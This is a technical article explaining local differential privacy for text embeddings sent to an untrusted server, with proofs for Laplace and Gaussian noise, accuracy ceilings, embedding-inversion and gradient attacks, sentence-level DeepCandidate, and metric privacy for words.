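# Local differential privacy for text and speech embeddings sent to an untrusted server

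## The untrusted server and the two kinds of differential privacy

Local differential privacy is a method for collecting data from people who do not trust the collector. Each person's device adds random noise to the data before sending it, which puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer about the original from the noisy version. The idea comes from survey research, where the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 that people answering embarrassing questions deliberately give the wrong answer with a known probability. Google and Apple later built versions of the method into the Chrome browser and the iPhone to gather usage statistics (Karmitsa, Airola et al., *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, 2025).

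Local differential privacy has more recently been applied to text and speech. An encoder program turns a sentence, document or voice recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The list has a fixed length, commonly several hundred to a couple of thousand numbers. The device adds noise to the embedding and sends only the noisy version to a server, which uses it to train or run a model.

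A phone user might review a knee brace by writing, "Helped after my second operation, but the strap broke in a week." The phone (the client) encodes the review as a vector, adds noise, and sends the noisy vector to the seller's server with a positive or negative label. The server uses many such vectors and labels to train a classifier that predicts whether a review is favourable. The seller needs to know only whether the review is favourable, but the text also contains some of the user's medical history. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2020) built almost exactly this system in *Towards Differentially Private Text Representations*, using reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp.

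### Who sees what

During training, the raw review and its exact embedding stay on the phone. The server receives the noisy vector, the label, and any information the connection reveals about the sender. The noise protects only the vector, and the procedure of Lyu and colleagues does not randomise the label, so the label directly reveals whether this customer was satisfied. This hardly matters for a review of a knee brace, but training a classifier for signs of depression would require more sensitive labels.

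Once the classifier works, a new customer writes a review, the phone sends a noisy vector, and the server returns a prediction. *STAMP* (2026) covers this later stage, for text that a user sends to a remote language model whose owner sees only the randomised version. During training, the errors in thousands of vectors partly cancel out, but a prediction for one review has no other vectors to offset its noise.

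The usual assumption is that the server is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but its operator tries to work out the reviews from whatever arrives. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a malicious server, which alters the model it sends to clients so that their replies leak more. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) assumes that every party, including users, is honest but curious, and its system hides both texts and embeddings from its two servers.

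The attacker may also be an eavesdropper, as Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues note in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022). Someone who decrypts the transmission, or later copies the server's database, gets the same noisy vector as the server and can do no more with it than the server can. Local noise therefore still protects the user after a breach, as *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings of Text with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2026) notes.

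A user of the finished classifier sees only its predictions, but even those can leak information about the training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker queries a model to find out whether it was trained on a particular person's data.

The user still has to trust the code on the phone that adds the noise. If the seller also writes the app, this means trusting the seller, though an outsider can inspect an app more easily than a remote server.

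### Why a list of numbers is not anonymous

An encoder is useful only because its vectors keep the meaning of the text. Reviews with similar content get similar vectors, and the same review gets the same vector each time. Anyone with access to the encoder can therefore encode a guess, such as "second knee operation", and measure how close it is to a stored vector. Organisations that store embeddings often treat them as harmless because a list of 768 numbers looks meaningless.

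An attacker can also encode millions of texts himself and train a second model to turn vectors back into words, rather than guess one text at a time. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced a method of this kind. Elaasar and Lopes used it in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) to recover 47.4% of short health-related instructions word for word from OpenAI embeddings with no added noise.

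Many attackers don't need to reconstruct the whole input. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered writers' private attributes from a model's internal vectors with better-than-chance accuracy. The server also usually receives the vector through a named account.

### Why federated learning leaves the server in a position of trust

One popular answer is federated learning, which keeps each user's reviews on their phone. The server sends each phone a copy of the model. The phone computes how the model's weights should change to fit its own reviews better (the gradient), and the server averages these updates from many phones.

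But the updates depend directly on the reviews. In a linear layer, the gradient is a product of two matrices, one of which holds the layer's internal vectors for the words the phone trained on. For a short text, the gradient therefore reveals a small subspace that contains those vectors, and a server that knows the model can search for words whose vectors lie in it.

Kalikman and colleagues ran such a search against modern language models. They reconstructed text from the gradient of a single 16-token text on Google's Gemma-3-4B (a token is a word or part of one) and scored 98.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap. They also attacked a smaller encoder with a classification task, which is closer to the sentiment example, and scored 90.8 for one text and 60.3 for a batch of sixteen.

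Averaging updates over many phones does not by itself guarantee privacy. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by one of the clients, who sees only the average. The attacker compares the model before and after a round, subtracts his own contribution, proposes sentences that might explain the remainder, and checks each against the gradient. He then subtracts each confirmed sentence's contribution from the total, which makes the next one easier to find. On averages too large for earlier attacks, this recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences exactly. The full attack works on one family of model architectures, and the share of sentences it recovers falls towards zero as the average includes more text, so it does not show that every deployment is unsafe.

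Federated learning changes what the server receives, but it does not remove the need to trust the server. Lyu and colleagues observe that most federated systems assume a trusted aggregator.

### Central and local definitions

Differential privacy puts a number on leakage. In the central version, which dates from 2006, a trusted party holds everyone's raw data and adds noise to what it releases. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, give the definition in this form. A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases z and z′ that differ in one person's entry, and for every set S of possible outputs,

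Pr[A(z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(z′) ∈ S].

Here z might be the seller's whole collection of reviews, z′ the same collection with the knee-brace review swapped for another, and the output the trained classifier. A small ε means training is almost equally likely to produce any given classifier from either collection. At ε = 0, the output would be perfectly private but useless, because it would not depend on the data at all. The standard way to train a neural network under this definition is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum, but the seller still reads every review.

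The local version moves the noise to the phone. A randomised procedure M is ε-locally differentially private if, for every two inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues obtain the local definition by applying the central definition's inequality to a database with one person in it. Any two possible entries then count as neighbours, so the noisy vector for the knee-brace review has to be a plausible output for any other text the guarantee covers, such as a soup recipe or a rave about headphones. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) gives this strict requirement as a reason local privacy often makes text embeddings much less useful. It uses metric differential privacy instead, a weaker guarantee that multiplies ε by the distance between the two inputs.

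The two versions also protect different people. Central privacy protects people whose reviews were in the training data, but not a new customer who submits a review to the finished classifier. Maheshwari and colleagues draw this contrast for their encoder, which protects texts that were not in the training data.

### What ε means for a yes-or-no answer

Suppose the phone sends a single bit indicating whether the review mentions surgery. It sends the true bit with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite bit otherwise. This is randomised response, Warner's survey technique. The ratio of the probability of a true answer to that of a false one is exactly e^ε, the largest the local definition allows. The version that Kasiviswanathan and colleagues describe, which gives the true answer two thirds of the time, has ε = ln 2, or about 0.69.

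| | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the phone reports the truth | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| Largest change in the odds, e^ε | 2.7 times | 148 times |
| Belief after a "yes", if the server began at 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| Typical error in a count over 1,000 phones | about 30 people | about 3 people |

At ε = 1, a "yes" changes the server's estimate only slightly. At ε = 5, the phone sends a false answer about once in 150 times, so a "yes" can raise the server's estimate from 1% to more than 50%. The inequality holds in both cases, but it allows the server to learn much more at ε = 5. Karmitsa and colleagues put typical values below 1 for simple statistics and report that deep learning often relaxes this to 10, where e^ε is about 22,000.

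The last row shows that these unreliable answers are still useful in total, because the server can correct for the known probability of a false answer. If 600 of 1,000 phones have a true "yes", about 546 are expected to report "yes" at ε = 1. From a count of 546, the server can calculate an estimate of 600.

The same row shows how much accuracy is lost when the server is not trusted. A trusted party that counted the true answers could publish the total at ε = 1 with a typical error of 1.4 people, because it adds noise only once. With a million phones, its error would still be 1.4 people, while the local error would grow to around 960. That is only a tenth of a percentage point of the population, so local collection suits services with very many users.

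### The terms of a guarantee

Many systems, including any that rely on Gaussian noise, add a small slack term, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality. A phone that sent the raw review with probability δ, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy this definition. With a million users and δ = 0.00001, the guarantee would therefore allow about ten reviews to be fully exposed. For this reason, Karmitsa and colleagues advise setting δ far below one divided by the number of people.

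An ε is meaningful only for a stated unit of privacy, which is whatever may differ between two inputs that must be hard to tell apart. The unit is one token in *STAMP* and the whole text a user holds in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*. The knee-brace review has twelve words, so adding independent noise to each word at ε = 1 gives a bound of only ε = 12 for the whole review. The bound is weaker still for a user who writes many reviews.

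Sensitivity is the largest distance between the embeddings of any two inputs that the guarantee covers, and it sets the amount of noise. With the commonly used Laplace noise, the scale of the noise on each number in the vector is the sensitivity divided by ε. If the encoder can produce arbitrarily large numbers, the sensitivity is infinite and no finite amount of noise is enough, so the phone must limit the vector to a fixed range before adding noise.

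The post-processing rule states that no computation on a private output can weaken its privacy guarantee, as long as the computation does not use the raw data again. The server in Lyu and colleagues' system can therefore pass over the noisy vectors 50 times in training without weakening the guarantee. The rule also covers the finished classifier, its predictions, and anything an attacker computes from the vector.

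Composition is the rule that privacy losses add up when the same data are sent repeatedly. If the phone sends the same review ten times with fresh noise, each time at ε = 1, the total is ε = 10, and the server can average the ten copies to reduce the noise. A sharper theorem gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, when each ε is small and δ may rise a little. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues use the simple sum in their definition of a local algorithm, which requires that a person's losses over all the questions they are asked add up to at most ε.

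### What proofs, accuracy tests and attacks can show

A correct proof limits what any attacker can learn from the output, including one who already knows a lot about the user or uses a method nobody has published yet. This guarantee holds only if the sensitivity is right and the code adds the noise that the proof assumes. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, explains how to assess such claims.

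An accuracy test measures how much the noise reduces accuracy on one dataset, with one encoder and one task. Noise that leaves sentiment detectable may hide finer distinctions, and we can't predict from a privacy proof which distinctions will remain detectable.

A successful attack gives a lower bound on leakage, but a failed attack shows very little about how private the data is. Kalikman and colleagues added faint noise, with a standard deviation of 0.00001, to the gradient of a single text. The score of DAGER, a strong earlier attack, fell from 93.7 to zero, which on its own would have looked like a successful defence. Their own attack scored 97.4 at the same noise level.

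## How noise on a whole text's embedding yields a proof of privacy

A phone can protect the whole knee-brace review by running the encoder, rescaling the resulting vector to a fixed size, adding random noise to every number in it, and sending the result. Maheshwari and colleagues use this procedure in FEDERATE, their system for training text classifiers. Their short proof that it satisfies local differential privacy depends on the rescaling.

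### Rescaling the vector

Most encoders set no limit on the size of their vectors, so the phone has to impose one to keep the sensitivity finite. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* faces the same problem when it adds up embeddings. It chooses a bound that pairs of inputs exceed only with negligible probability, and counts that probability towards δ.

FEDERATE makes the bound hold for every text. The phone adds up the absolute values of the vector's coordinates, a total known as the L1 norm, and divides each coordinate by it. The vector (3, −1, 0, 4) becomes (0.375, −0.125, 0, 0.5). Every text now has an embedding with L1 norm 1, so for any two embeddings v and v′,

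‖v − v′‖₁ ≤ ‖v‖₁ + ‖v′‖₁ = 2.

The distance reaches 2 when the two vectors are exact opposites or when no position is non-zero in both, so the sensitivity is 2.

Rescaling every vector to a chosen norm C discards its original length and keeps its direction. In *DP-Forward*, Du, Yue and colleagues (2023) also consider clipping, which shrinks vectors longer than C to norm C and leaves the rest unchanged. Both methods give a sensitivity of 2C. They prefer rescaling because the signal and the noise then both grow in proportion to C, so the choice of C hardly matters.

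Limiting each coordinate to the range from 0 to 1 is not an equivalent precaution, because two vectors of 768 numbers can both meet that limit and still be 768 apart in L1 distance, which Lyu and colleagues overlooked.

### The proof for Laplace noise

The Laplace distribution with scale b has density (1/(2b))·e^(−|t|/b). The density peaks at zero, and values drawn from the distribution have an average absolute value of b. The phone sets b = 2/ε and draws a separate noise value for each coordinate.

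Let v and v′ be the rescaled embeddings of any two texts x and x′, and let z be any vector that the server might receive. The noise values are independent, so the density of z is a product over coordinates. The constants cancel in the ratio, which leaves

p(z | x) / p(z | x′) = exp( (ε/2) · Σᵢ ( |zᵢ − v′ᵢ| − |zᵢ − vᵢ| ) ).

By the triangle inequality, each term in the sum is at most |vᵢ − v′ᵢ|. The whole sum is then at most ‖v − v′‖₁, which is at most 2, so

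p(z | x) / p(z | x′) ≤ exp( (ε/2) · 2 ) = e^ε.

Since this holds at every point z, it also holds for the probability of any set of outputs, which is the definition of ε-local differential privacy.

The proof uses no property of the encoder or the texts, so it covers a one-line review and a ten-page letter equally. It would still hold if the server had supplied the encoder, provided that the phone itself rescales the embedding and draws the noise. The code needs a rule for an encoder that returns all zeros, because rescaling that output would make the phone divide by zero.

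### Gaussian noise and the limits of its usual formula

The proof for Gaussian noise uses a different measure of size, the L2 norm, which is the ordinary length of a vector. The phone divides each embedding by its length, so all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. No two points on that sphere are more than 2 apart, so the sensitivity S is again 2.

Gaussian noise needs the slack term δ because the ratio between two Gaussian densities grows without limit far from the centre, so some rare outputs always break the e^ε bound. The classical formula for the standard deviation of the noise is

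σ = S · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Its proof covers only values of ε below 1, and *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) showed that the formula cannot hold for all larger values. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the density ratio at the vector the phone sends. For two texts at distance S, this loss follows a Gaussian distribution with mean S²/(2σ²). Because the formula makes σ shrink in proportion to 1/ε, the mean loss grows with ε², while the promised limit grows only with ε. With δ = 0.00001, the mean loss exceeds the limit once ε passes 47.

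The guarantee fails well before that point. At the same δ, the formula adds more noise than necessary up to about ε = 8 and too little from about ε = 9. At ε = 20, the true δ is about 0.0015, 150 times the stated value. Balle and Wang also prove that, for any δ of practical interest, σ must be at least S/√(2ε).

They replace the formula with an exact condition. Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

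Φ(S/2σ − εσ/S) − e^ε · Φ(−S/2σ − εσ/S) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The two probabilities concern the outputs for which the density ratio exceeds e^ε. The first is the chance of landing among them from one text, and the second is the chance from the other text. A computer finds the smallest σ that meets the condition by a simple numerical search. This method, the analytic Gaussian mechanism, needs σ = 7.46 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for vectors of length 1, where the classical formula would give 9.69.

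### The numbers in 768 dimensions

BERT, a widely used text encoder, produces vectors of 768 numbers. After rescaling to L1 norm 1, their average absolute value is 1/768, or about 0.0013. At ε = 10, which is a loose guarantee, the Laplace scale is 0.2, so the noise added to each number has an average absolute value about 150 times as large. The two averages would be equal at ε = 1,536.

Gaussian noise does better on this measure. A 768-dimensional vector of length 1 has a typical coordinate of 1/√768, or 0.036, and the exact condition at ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001 gives σ = 1.00. The noise in each coordinate of a single noisy vector is therefore still about 28 times the signal.

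### Why a classifier can still work

A classifier can separate favourable from unfavourable reviews without recovering all 768 numbers. It may need only one weighted sum of them, which measures the vector's position along one direction. The Gaussian noise vector is about 28 units long, but that length is spread over 768 directions, so the noise has a standard deviation of only 1 along any one direction.

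Suppose the encoder maps every favourable review to one point on the sphere and every unfavourable review to the opposite point. The signal along the line between them is +1 or −1, so a classifier that checks the sign is right 84% of the time. Real reviews are rarely so well separated. If the two classes were only 0.5 apart, its accuracy would fall to 60%.

With Laplace noise, classification accuracy depends heavily on how the encoder arranges its information. If two opposite vectors again have L1 norm 1, and ε = 10, the best classifier is right 99.7% of the time when each vector puts its whole weight on a single coordinate, but only about 57% of the time when each spreads its weight evenly over all 768. This is because every coordinate receives the same amount of noise, however little information it carries. Training the encoder with the noise included, as Maheshwari and colleagues do, therefore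 favours vectors that put the useful information in few coordinates.

The classifier must also find the right direction, which is easier with more clients. If the server averages 10,000 noisy vectors from favourable reviews, the Gaussian noise on each coordinate falls from 1 to 0.01, well below the typical coordinate of 0.036. With a million, it falls to 0.001. More generally, *Classification under local differential privacy* (2019) describes a noise method and a classifier, and proves that the classifier's error approaches the lowest possible as the number of clients grows, whatever the distribution of the data. The error falls more slowly than it would with raw data.

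### Fewer dimensions

One remedy is to shorten the vector before adding noise. With 64 numbers instead of 768, the average coordinate at L1 norm 1 rises to 0.016 in magnitude, and Laplace noise at ε = 10 is 13 times as large as the average coordinate, down from 150 times.

Reducing the number of dimensions helps less directly with Gaussian noise. The exact condition does not contain the number of dimensions, so σ stays at 1 and the noise along each direction is unchanged. Having fewer dimensions still leaves the server fewer directions to search during training. It can also help with a single prediction if the discarded dimensions described things irrelevant to the task, such as the writer's choice of topic, because the useful part then takes up more of the vector's fixed length after rescaling.

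*Private Release of Text Embedding Vectors* (Feyisetan and Kasiviswanathan, 2021) shortens vectors of 300 numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix before adding noise. Such a projection roughly preserves the distances between points (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). The paper compares this method with an earlier one that adds noise in all 300 dimensions, where the noise vector has an average length of 300/ε. At ε = 10, projecting first raised accuracy from 53.2% to 73.0% on a dataset of questions in six categories, and from 64.0% to 71.0% on customer reviews. On movie reviews, accuracy rose only from 55.6% to 58.1%, while a standard sentence encoder without noise scored 81.1%. Both methods give metric differential privacy, so their ε of 10 is a weaker guarantee than FEDERATE's.

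A random matrix reveals nothing about anyone's text. A projection fitted to the clients' texts might keep more of the useful information, but fitting it would use up some of the privacy budget. Du and colleagues instead train the projection along with the rest of the model. They leave the projection optional because it requires changes to the model and can discard information that the task needs.

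### A ceiling on accuracy when new inputs are noisy

When a new customer sends a single noisy vector, the privacy guarantee limits how often any classifier can be right, no matter how much data the server trained on.

Suppose half of new reviews are favourable. Let a be the chance that the classifier answers "favourable" when the review is favourable, and b the chance that it gives the same answer when the review is unfavourable. The classifier sees only the noisy vector, so by post-processing its answers obey the same ε bound as the vector. This gives b ≥ e^(−ε)·a and 1 − a ≥ e^(−ε)·(1 − b). Adding the two inequalities gives

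b + (1 − a) ≥ e^(−ε) · ( a + (1 − b) ).

The left side is twice the classifier's error rate, and the bracketed term on the right is twice its accuracy. The error rate is therefore at least e^(−ε) times the accuracy. Since they add up to 1, the accuracy is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

That is exactly the chance of a true answer in randomised response. If the phone could work out whether the review is favourable, it could send that one bit by randomised response and match the best possible result. Sending an embedding makes sense when the phone can't classify the review, or when the server uses the vector for several tasks.

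A cruder bound covers any number of classes of any size. If the classifier assigns any chosen reference text to a class with probability q, it correctly classifies a text from that class with probability at most e^ε·q. The values of q over all classes add up to 1, so accuracy is at most e^ε times the share of texts in the largest class. With 20 equally common classes and ε = 1, accuracy is at most 13.6%.

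In *Differential Privacy* (2011), Alvim, Andrés and colleagues proved a sharper limit on how much an ε-private output can reveal. For one person with v equally likely values, it implies that the best guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε), which is 12.5% in the same example. They also showed that some mechanism reaches the limit, so no better general bound exists. For a yes-or-no value, *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022) gives an equivalent bound on leakage, log(2e^ε/(1 + e^ε)).

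When one of two classes is more common, the maximum accuracy is the larger of that class's share and e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If 80% of reviews are favourable and ε = 1, no classifier that sees only noisy vectors can be more accurate than one that always answers "favourable".

For Gaussian noise, the distance between embeddings gives a tighter upper bound on how often an attacker can guess correctly. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) shows that privacy is weakest when the attacker must guess between the two inputs that are easiest to tell apart, each equally likely, and that the best attacker's success depends only on how much the two output distributions overlap. For two Gaussian distributions with centres S apart, the best rule is to choose the nearer centre. This is right with probability Φ(S/2σ), which is the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on two balanced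 classes.

| ε | Ceiling for any ε-LDP method | Gaussian σ for vectors of length 1 (δ = 0.00001) | Ceiling with that Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 7.46 | 55.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 3.99 | 59.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.16 | 67.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.20 | 79.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 84.1% |

The two ceilings differ so much because ε describes the most revealing outputs, which are rare with Gaussian noise. A typical output at ε = 10 shifts the odds by far less than the factor of 22,000 that the definition permits. An attacker who starts with even odds that a review mentions surgery, and sees one Gaussian vector at ε = 10, faces the same ceiling and will be right at most 84.1% of the time.

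Readers can also use the table to check published results. If a system's reported accuracy is 90% on two balanced classes at ε = 1, either its test inputs had no noise or its true ε is larger. The ceiling doesn't apply when customers download the finished classifier and run it on their own phones, because their reviews then need no noise.

Removing noise afterwards can't raise the ceiling, because the ceiling covers anything computed from the noisy vector. Balle and Wang recommend that the recipient denoise the vector with standard statistical estimators, since the amount of noise is public. Denoising brings the vector closer to the original on average, and in their tests on averages of synthetic data it sometimes reduced the error by orders of magnitude in high dimensions.

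*Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Zheng, 2025) calculates a minimum for how well a particular classifier will do, which a ceiling does not provide. The method finds the margin within which an input can move without changing the classifier's answer, then calculates the probability that the noise stays within that margin. In a one-dimensional example, the classifier gives the same answer anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and the true input is 0.5. Laplace noise of scale 1/ε stays within the margin of 0.3 with probability 1 − e^(−0.3ε), which is 45% at ε = 2 and 80% at about ε = 5.4.

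Zheng found that such minimums came closest to measured accuracy when inputs had few dimensions. With more dimensions, the noise is less likely to stay within the margin on every coordinate at once. At 768 dimensions and ε = 10, FEDERATE's noise would do so half the time only if the margin were 1.4 on each coordinate, but the absolute values of the whole vector add up to 1. A classifier that takes a weighted sum can be right far more often than this calculation implies, because many of the errors cancel out.

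### Protecting one sentence at a time

Another way to limit the damage from noise is to weaken the privacy guarantee. *Sentence-level Privacy for Document Embeddings* (Meehan, Mrini and Chaudhuri, 2022) changes the unit of privacy from the whole text to a single sentence. Its definition, SentDP, applies the inequality from local differential privacy only to pairs of documents that differ in one sentence. The replacement can be any sentence, so SentDP is much stricter than a definition that hides a single word among similar words. *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings of Text with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* cites a definition with a different unit, in which two sentences count as neighbours if they differ by at most five consecutive words.

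Privacy losses add up over sentences as they do over words, so a fifteen-sentence review with ε = 10 per sentence has only the much weaker guarantee of ε = 150 for the whole review. A diagnosis mentioned in one sentence gets the full per-sentence protection, while one mentioned throughout the review gets much less. Meehan and colleagues rely on the same effect for accuracy, since a review usually expresses its sentiment in several sentences.

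The DeepCandidate method replaces the private document's embedding with that of a public document, instead of adding noise to the vector. The phone holds a fixed list of 5,000 embeddings of public documents of the same kind, such as other people's published reviews. It picks one at random, with a strong preference for those that resemble the private document, and sends it to the server.

To measure resemblance, the phone encodes each sentence of the private document as a point and scores each candidate by its Tukey depth, a measure of how central the candidate is among those points. Any flat plane through the candidate divides the sentences into two groups, and the depth is the size of the smallest group that any such plane can produce. A candidate in the middle of ten sentences can have a depth of up to 5, and one outside the cluster has a depth of 0. An exact calculation would take far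 too long in 768 dimensions, so the phone checks only a limited number of randomly oriented planes and uses the size of the smallest group it finds.

The phone then chooses one candidate, with probability proportional to the weight e^(ε·depth/2), a standard technique called the exponential mechanism. Replacing one sentence moves one point, which changes any candidate's depth by at most 1 and its weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of all the weights also changes by at most that factor. The probability of choosing any given candidate is its weight divided by the sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε. This bound proves the privacy guarantee and does not depend on the number of dimensions.

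The result depends instead on the number of sentences and the supply of good candidates. Meehan and colleagues calculate what is needed to pick a deep candidate at least 95% of the time when all the others have depth 0. At ε = 3, the list must contain 55 candidates with a depth of at least 5, which is possible only for documents of ten or more sentences. At ε = 10, five candidates of depth 2 are enough, and at ε = 23, one candidate of depth 1 is enough. The method would not help with the knee-brace review, which is a single sentence. Every candidate would have the same depth, so the phone would choose completely at random.

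Ordinary sentence embeddings may leave few public documents near the middle of a private one, or may crowd all documents so close together that a deep candidate carries little information about the private document. Meehan and colleagues therefore add layers to a standard encoder, SBERT. They sort public documents into 50 clusters and train the new layers so that a simple model can tell the clusters apart. This separates different kinds of documents, so a deep candidate is more likely to be of the same kind as the private document.

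They tested the method on 60,000 book reviews in four genres, about 11,000 newsgroup posts in nine categories, and 29,000 movie reviews labelled positive or negative. They measured accuracy by macro F1, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and gives each class equal weight. One rival method limited each coordinate of the sentence embeddings to a fixed range and added Laplace noise. It did little better than random guessing at every ε they tried, which is consistent with the arithmetic for 768 dimensions. A second rival randomised each word separately, under a weaker definition of privacy, and became fairly accurate only from about ε = 30.

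DeepCandidate was useful at much lower values of ε. At ε = 10, where the other two methods did no better than guessing, its scores rose with document length, and documents with more than 10 to 15 sentences tended to get good embeddings. Beyond ε = 25 it stopped improving, at roughly 10–15% below the score without privacy, because by then the phone chooses the best candidate almost every time, and the best of 5,000 public documents only approximates the private one.

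The short list also limits leakage however large ε is, because the server learns only which of 5,000 public documents the phone chose, at most about 12 bits of information. But the method needs plenty of public text that resembles the private text. In these experiments the candidates came from the training portion of the same dataset as the test documents, which is about as close a match as possible. A company with public product reviews could come close to this, but a hospital classifying patients' messages would find it much harder.

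## Word-level noise and guarantees that depend on distance

Metric differential privacy changes one term in the local definition, so that the bound depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where d is the distance between the inputs. Applied to the knee-brace review, it makes "knee" hard to tell from "ankle" but allows the server to tell "knee" from "soup" quite easily.

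The idea comes from location privacy. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012) used it for phones that report their position to location-based services. The phone reports a randomly shifted position, and the probability density of reporting a given point falls as e^(−ε·distance), where distance is measured from the true position. The service learns roughly which part of town the user is in, but not the street.

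Both earlier definitions are special cases of this formula. It becomes ordinary local differential privacy if every two different inputs are at distance 1. It becomes central differential privacy if d counts the rows in which two databases differ, as *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) explains.

### An ε with units

In ordinary differential privacy ε is a pure number, but in the metric version it is a number per unit of distance, so its value is meaningless without the unit. With ε = 1 per kilometre, a report can change the odds between two places a kilometre apart by a factor of up to 2.7, and between two places ten kilometres apart by a factor of up to 22,000. If distance is measured in metres, the same noise has ε = 0.001 per metre.

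Word embeddings have no agreed unit of distance. Doubling every number in a table of word vectors preserves the relations between words but doubles the distances, so the same ε gives a much weaker guarantee. An ε of 10 in one paper may therefore be stricter than an ε of 2 in another. Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard mechanism for words in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, and they do not claim that it provides a guarantee in the classical sense.

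*BRR* (Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan, 2021) proposes a way to convert ε between embedding spaces. It multiplies each mechanism's ε by the average distance between pairs of words in its space, and treats two mechanisms as equally private when the products match. If the average distance is 8 in one space and 120 in another, ε = 15 in the first corresponds to ε = 1 in the second. Using the largest distance instead of the average would be just as reasonable, but it gives a different answer. *BRR* uses the average, and reports that the maximum would have made its own method look significantly better.

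### Adding noise to one word

The mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues handles each word separately. For the word "knee" in a space of 300 dimensions, it works as follows:

1. Look up the vector for "knee" in a public table such as GloVe.
2. Draw 300 independent Gaussian numbers and divide them by their overall length, which gives a random direction.
3. Draw a length from the gamma distribution with shape 300 and scale 1/ε.
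4. Move the vector by that length in that direction.
5. Find the word whose vector is nearest to the result, and output that word.

Steps 2 and 3 together produce multivariate Laplace noise, whose density at a point z is proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖). The density is highest at zero, but in 300 dimensions there is much more volume far from zero than near it, so the length of the noise averages 300/ε, with a standard deviation of only 17.3/ε.

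The proof uses the triangle inequality, as the proof for whole texts does. For any noisy vector z, the densities under two words w and w′ differ by a factor of at most e^(ε‖w − w′‖), which is what the definition allows. Because the guarantee depends on the distance, the phone doesn't need to bound it and can skip the rescaling step.

Step 5 is post-processing and does not affect the proof. The phone could stop at step 4 and send the noisy vector with the same guarantee. Feyisetan and colleagues convert the vector back to a word so that existing text software can read the output. They assumed a trusted curator who collects the words and passes noisy versions to an analyst. The procedure could in principle run on the phone instead, but Carvalho and colleagues point out that the vectors and the index for searching them can take up several gigabytes.

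Ordinary local differential privacy would be impractical here because the vocabulary is so large. With an ε of 10 and a vocabulary of 400,000 equally likely words, the server could identify the right word at most 5.2% of the time, by a limit that Alvim and colleagues proved. Feyisetan and colleagues add that only a tiny share of the vocabulary is related to the original word, so the replacement would hardly ever preserve the meaning.

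### The same word or an unrelated one

In *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the metric privacy mechanism on 5,000 random words. At every ε, it almost always returned either the original word or a word far away from it, and seldom one of the original word's 100 nearest neighbours. One would instead expect metric privacy to replace "knee" mostly with close relatives such as "ankle".

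This happens because the noise, like the Gaussian noise on whole texts, is spread over so many directions that hardly any of it points towards a given word. In their measurements of the 300-dimensional GloVe table, which has 400,000 words, a word's nearest neighbour is on average 5.8 units away. The noise at ε = 10 is about 30 units long, but a noisy vector 30 units from "knee" is typically about 30.6 units from the nearest neighbour of "knee", so "knee" is still closer.

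The noisy vector ends up closer to the neighbour than to the original word only if the noise moves it more than 2.9, half the distance between the two words, along the line towards the neighbour. The noise along that line has a standard deviation of √301/ε, or 1.7 at ε = 10. The table applies this calculation to a word with average distances.

| ε | Mean length of the noise | Original beats its nearest neighbour | Nearest neighbour beats the 101st | Largest change in the odds between original and nearest neighbour |
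|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 57% | 52% | 330 times |
| 5 | 60 | 80% | 61% | 4 × 10¹² times |
| 10 | 30 | 95% | 72% | 10²⁵ times |
| 20 | 15 | 99.96% | 88% | 2 × 10⁵⁰ times |

At ε = 10, the original word has a large advantage over its nearest neighbour, but that neighbour has only a small advantage over the 101st. When the noise replaces the original, the replacement therefore usually comes from outside the 100 nearest neighbours, because there are so many more words there. Suppose 10,000 words lie 10 units away. Each has only a 0.2% chance of being closer to the noisy vector than the original is, but about 20 of them can be expected to be closer. The 100 nearest neighbours have a chance of at most 5% each, so fewer than five of them can be expected to be closer.

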